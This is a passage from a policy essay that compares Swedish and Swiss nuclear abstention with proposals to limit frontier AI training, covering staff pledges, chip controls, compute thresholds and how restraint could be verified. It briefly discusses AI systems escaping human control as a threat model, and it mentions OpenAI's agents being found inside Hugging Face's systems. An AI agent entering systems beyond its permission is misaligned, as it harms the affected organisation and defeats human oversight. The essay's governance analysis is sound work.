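The signatories reply that a laboratory that stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Their argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it does not explain why they made no conditional promise, such as to slow down if every other leading laboratory agreed to do the same and outsiders could verify it. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause came close to such a promise.

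The Göttingen scientists had an easier choice than AI researchers do, because they could refuse to build bombs and still have careers in nuclear power. But the two fields overlapped more than their declaration suggested. Otto Haxel, one of the eighteen signatories, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was necessarily also a factory for nuclear explosives. Researchers at a frontier AI laboratory would find it harder still to work only on the safe part, because a model's programming skill makes it useful both to customers and for building its successor.

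### Whose interests a warning serves

Lorenz argues that moral responsibility was only one of several motives behind the Göttingen declaration. The physicists also wanted public support for reactor research, and several who had worked in nuclear research under the Nazis had reputations to protect. They warned about bombs but not about reactor accidents, although they probably knew of the dangers.

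AI companies give similar grounds for suspicion. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so the letter was not simply a staff revolt against management. When companies warn that a product may soon escape human control, they also advertise how powerful it is. Frontier companies might benefit from rules that hold back cheaper competitors. The letter came out during a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In that dispute Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "distillation", or training a model on a rival's outputs, though it denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models.

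But the industry's interests are divided. Zuckerberg and Huang also run companies with a great deal at stake, and they have lobbied for lighter oversight. A real slowdown would delay the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need to repay their investors, and would probably reduce the value of their employees' shares. Hinton, who has no laboratory to promote, gives similar warnings.

People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. The physicists wanted money for reactors, but they were right about tactical bombs. Motives matter less when outsiders can check the facts, as Hugging Face could when it found OpenAI's agents in its own systems. Claims about what an unreleased model might do next year are much harder to check, so the public has to rely more on people whose employers stand to gain or lose.

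### What happens when staff leave

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The project completed its bomb the next year without him. A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory today is also unlikely to stop a training run. Leaving may remove one of the people most likely to object to the next run, which is a common argument for staying.

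Rotblat had more influence afterwards, as the long-serving secretary-general of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. Sachse cites research by Matthew Evangelista that credits Pugwash with some influence on the 1972 treaty on missile defence and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. If that is right, a scientist who gives up the work can still help to limit it, but this may take decades and requires governments willing to negotiate.

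Employees are much harder to replace when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies continued the work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. They made this threat to restore a chief executive, but it could also have stopped a training run.

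Employees acting together across companies would address the weakness that Project Maven exposed. In 2026, after Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

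The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could use the same approach for frontier training. They could pledge to stop work on automated AI research under agreed conditions. The pledge would take effect only when enough people at every leading American laboratory had signed, so no company would lose its staff while its American rivals kept theirs. However, the pledge would not cover Chinese laboratories, and employees would risk their jobs and shares, whereas the July letter required only a signature.

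## What the cases share and where they differ

Sweden and Switzerland each gave up a weapon its government had seriously considered. None of the six AI cases has produced a national limit on how capable a model may be, though the EU can order a dangerous model off its market. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Able to build? | Who decides | Main domestic force | What it limited | Strongest rival explanation | Durability |
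|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1945–1968 | Yes, given time | Government and parliament | Split in the governing party | Making a bomb | American pressure and expected protection | Since 1968, but under debate in 2026 |
| Switzerland, 1945–1988 | Only with foreign uranium | Government and parliament | Anger over the Mirage overspend | Planning for a bomb | No secure uranium supply | By treaty since 1977 |
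| European Union | Not yet | EU institutions and member states | Self-image as a rule-maker | Terms of sale | Economic interest in a single market | Law in force, some parts postponed |
| Nordic-led middle powers | Mostly not | National leaders | Self-image as middle powers | Nothing | Warnings from AI companies | Non-binding |
| Sweden and Switzerland today | No | Governments | No large campaign | Nothing at the frontier | Cost and lack of chips | Both want more computing power |
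| Britain | Partly, through Google DeepMind | Government, but Google can move work | Campaign in Parliament | Nothing by law | Hacking incidents and diplomatic ambition | Voluntary testing, pact not yet agreed |
| Public opinion, mainly American | Yes | Companies, president, Congress, states and towns | Local voters | Some data-centre sites | Dislike of noise, bills and pollution | Local, and developers can build elsewhere |
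| Scientists and laboratory staff | Their employers can | Company executives | Staff warnings | One model release, delayed | Security breaches | The company can reverse it |

### When domestic forces mattered

Opponents of the bomb had the most influence where they could split the party in power. Inga Thorsson, an opponent, sat on the Swedish Social Democrats' board, so Tage Erlander had a reason to wait even while slightly more voters favoured the bomb than opposed it. The Swiss Social Democrats were also divided, but they did not lead the government, and their national party recommended voting against a ban.

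Visible costs also helped. Overspending on Mirage fighters damaged a Swiss weapons programme, though few citizens knew what the programme itself cost. Swedish researchers needed new money every year, so ministers could end the preparations in 1966 by rejecting a budget request.

Both governments could postpone the decision without losing much. Swedish weapon design had to wait for civilian reactors, so supporters of the bomb gave up little by agreeing to a delay. Both countries also had another source of security. Swedish officers expected American help, and NATO's forces shielded Switzerland.

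Two cases with the same outcome cannot show which of these conditions was necessary, but a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, allows a rough check. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he expected that China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might all acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India and South Africa went on to build them, and Israel almost certainly did too. None of the four had a superpower guarantee it trusted. Australia, Japan and West Germany, which had American alliances, did not build nuclear weapons, and Sweden did not build them either. Outside protection therefore looks more important than a divided party or a visible cost, although the United States could also put pressure on the countries it protected.

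The AI cases only partly meet these conditions. Dozens of British MPs have backed ControlAI's statement, but they have not threatened to split the governing party. Data centres visibly burden their neighbours, and American voters have restricted them. A government can postpone its own AI programme, but postponing a law leaves private developers free to continue. The hardest condition to meet is another source of security. A country that gave up frontier AI would want reliable access to foreign models or proof that its rivals had stopped too. The American cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made reliable access look doubtful, and nobody can yet supply the proof.

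### Companies that can move

The Swedish and Swiss governments could end their nuclear programmes by refusing to pay for them, but frontier AI is funded by private companies that can move it abroad, as Google could with DeepMind's work. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligent machines, warns that a ban may drive development underground or offshore.

Governments can still influence a foreign company by regulating its sales, as the EU does, or its supplies. Controlling supplies is closer to how governments limit nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

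An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. One of the main disputes about the nuclear analogy is whether AI has such a bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it does not. Very few companies make advanced chips, but smugglers have already taken large numbers to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

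Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, sees more opportunity in the same facts. Because most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, he wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and fund ways of monitoring what the chips do (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). He agrees that the bottleneck may not last, so he wants governments to act soon.

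The two positions are partly about different targets. Chip controls are a poor way to stop a criminal from running a small model at home, but they could affect a company that needs tens of thousands of chips for one training run. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) similarly thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training meets the last two criteria today, but people still dispute how serious the risks are.

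### Giving up an option

McNamara's list shows that Washington took Sweden's nuclear option seriously. Switzerland was not on it. In AI, most middle powers resemble Switzerland or are further behind, so they would give up little by promising not to build frontier models.

Hedging can make such a promise politically easier for a country that does have an option. "Freedom of action" let Swedish supporters of the bomb accept a delay without admitting defeat, and by the time the government gave up the option, hardly anyone was defending it. A country could do something similar with AI by keeping its researchers and data centres but agreeing not to use them for frontier training.

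The AI version would be less stable. Sweden had no plutonium-extraction plant, so it would have needed years to turn its knowledge into weapons. But a country with enough chips could start a prohibited training run almost at once. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

He proposes a different kind of hedging, in which a government lets development continue but keeps the ability to stop it later. His measures include compulsory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. People who disagree about the danger could all support these measures, just as both wings of Erlander's party accepted research without a decision to build. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same thing.

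Barnett admits that nobody knows how long this option would last. The world might already have too many untracked chips, or a laboratory might already have trained a dangerous model, by the time governments recognised the problem. Public dependence on AI would also make a later halt more expensive. Delay helped Swedish opponents of the bomb because a Swedish weapon became less likely while they campaigned, whereas frontier AI would become more powerful and more useful during a campaign against it.

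### Danger from systems built elsewhere

Sweden removed one possible reason for a Soviet attack by giving up its nuclear weapons program, though it was still exposed to a wider nuclear war. A country that chooses not to develop frontier AI gets less protection, because a system that escapes human control in California or Beijing could harm people anywhere.

How much abstention reduces risk depends on which country abstains. Suppose two companies in different countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building a system nobody can control. If both continue, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 19 per cent. If one country stops its company, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If a third country with no frontier developer promises not to build, the chance stays at 19 per cent. The example assumes that the remaining company carries on as before. It might take more care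 without a close rival, or it might hire the other company's researchers and speed up.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that if only cautious developers stop, others will continue towards superintelligence. It therefore proposes a coalition built around the United States and China. Critics of a moratorium reply that each state would still have an incentive to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

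*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question that claim, considering how capable the rivals are, how large the winner's advantage would be and how uncertain everyone is. Self-interest could favour stopping. For example, a state might be sure to win the race, value winning at 100 points and value a loss of human control at minus 1,000. It should then prefer that nobody builds superintelligence once the chance of losing control exceeds about 9 per cent. A state less confident of winning should prefer this at a lower risk. Either state would still need to know that its rival had stopped.

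Smaller countries may help create such an agreement before the great powers want one. Ireland's initiative of 1958 and Sweden's proposal of 1961 came years before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that gives more weight to the superpowers. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The argument is that the later treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

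The two explanations are compatible, since small states can prepare a proposal that powerful ones adopt later. The Nordic call may turn out to be such a proposal, but Hatz's review finds no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. China could also see an AI treaty that preserved the American lead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

### A threshold that keeps shifting

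A state either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, and AI Frontiers points out that even an old, crude one changes how other states treat its owner. By contrast, the value of AI usually rises gradually with performance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise. Two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had passed a capability threshold.

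The nuclear line was less clear before a country had a finished weapon. Swedish officials argued for years about where research on protection against nuclear weapons ended and research on building them began. But the materials that were hard to obtain were identifiable, and a ban on plutonium production would have meant much the same in 1968 as in 1958.

Legislators trying to limit AI often use training compute as a proxy for capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. California's law applies at 10^26 FLOP. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, which is below the EU's lower threshold. By comparison, McNamara thought the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five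 in total.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil to contain the necessary traces. She concludes that controls work badly against a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because that capability soon becomes cheap. She thinks controls are more realistic if they aim to limit how many companies can train the most advanced models at any given time.

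A government could keep lowering its threshold, but this would bring more and more companies and universities under the rules. Even a strict cap on computation would not stop progress, because developers would continue to improve their data and algorithms. Barnett therefore thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on some AI research. Such restrictions would interfere with scientific freedom far more than a limit on a few large data centres, and would probably be harder to defend to voters.

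A dangerous model is also harder to get rid of than a bomb. South Africa could dismantle its six nuclear weapons, but a government could delete a model and still be unable to prove that no copy survived. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. He therefore wants limits to apply before training, whereas many current proposals apply before release.

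### Fourteen years against a few months

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, fourteen years after the public debate opened. AI developers can release several generations of models in the time Erlander took to go from first postponing a decision to settling on a policy.

Speed also affects how long an agreement can give its members to change their minds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a state wishing to leave should give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice should give the members time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires the necessary chips and starts to build.

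The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, but most countries leaving it would then need years to produce a weapon, which would give other governments time to offer protection or threaten sanctions. A country that still had its data centres when it left an AI agreement could start a large training run on the day its notice expired.

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power, as the American cut-off of Anthropic's models showed. Campaigners find it much harder to build a majority or win over a party within months. They could gain time with a law requiring developers to get permission before a very large training run. Under such a law, a government that delayed its decision would also delay the run, as Erlander's postponements delayed the Swedish bomb.

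### Showing others that a country is holding back

Even a sincere limit may not reassure other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper does not assume that the United States would stop building AI, so its idea of restraint differs from a national limit. But a government that limits training faces a similar credibility problem.

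A public promise puts a leader's reputation at risk. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough, because the advantage from breaking the promise could be enormous and a later leader might have different aims. Spending money on a gesture is no better, since an aggressive government would gladly pay to hide its intentions. They are more hopeful about a deposit that a country gets back only if it keeps its word, though the deposit might have to be extremely large.

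Checking compliance means establishing that known models lack the prohibited capabilities and that no secret models exist. The second task may require inspectors to track much of a country's computing power. The international nuclear inspections that Sweden and Switzerland accepted were easier in one respect, because inspectors were looking for physical materials.

Public opinion could make a promise more believable if voters would punish a leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest are unsure whether Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Voters who wanted the promised limit for their own safety would have a better reason to object. By the mid-1960s most Swedes opposed building a Swedish nuclear bomb, so a government that revived the programme would have risked losing support at home. Most Americans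 say AI is developing too fast, but few base their vote on it, so a foreign government would have little reason to rely on them to hold a president to a promise.

The division between companies and governments adds another difficulty. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If so, the Chinese government might not believe an American promise of restraint that covered only government laboratories and let companies carry on.

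### What to take from the nuclear analogy

Two of the strongest objections to nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI lead to opposite policies. AI Frontiers regards AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology and would rather improve the standards and agencies that already govern medicines, aviation and telecommunications. MIRI thinks the nuclear model is too weak, because it lets the countries that already have a dangerous technology keep it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) calls for everyone, including the superpowers and their companies, to refrain from creating superintelligence until it is safe.

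MIRI prefers to compare its plan with wartime coalitions between rivals. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its annual national income on the war, which MIRI cites as evidence that countries will spend heavily to survive. MIRI's plan would still borrow tools from non-proliferation, such as export controls and chip monitoring.

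This comparison has a serious weakness, which MIRI partly acknowledges. The members of those coalitions could see an enemy army, whereas governments today disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, let alone whether it would be hostile or uncontrollable, and some expect to profit from building it. A coalition can form once its members agree on the threat, but governments can learn little from wartime history about how to reach that agreement.

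Hatz defends a more limited use of nuclear history, arguing that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Sweden's experience is a poor template for an AI law, but it helps identify what campaigners need, such as influence inside a governing party and a decision that the government can delay.

The Swedish and Swiss cases are least helpful for the countries that matter most to frontier AI. Neither country had the bomb when it gave up the option of building one, and none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has renounced its weapons. The treaties between Washington and Moscow on reducing strategic nuclear weapons would be a closer precedent for limits on American or Chinese AI. Barnett notes that both sides accepted intrusive inspections under those treaties despite deep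 mutual distrust.
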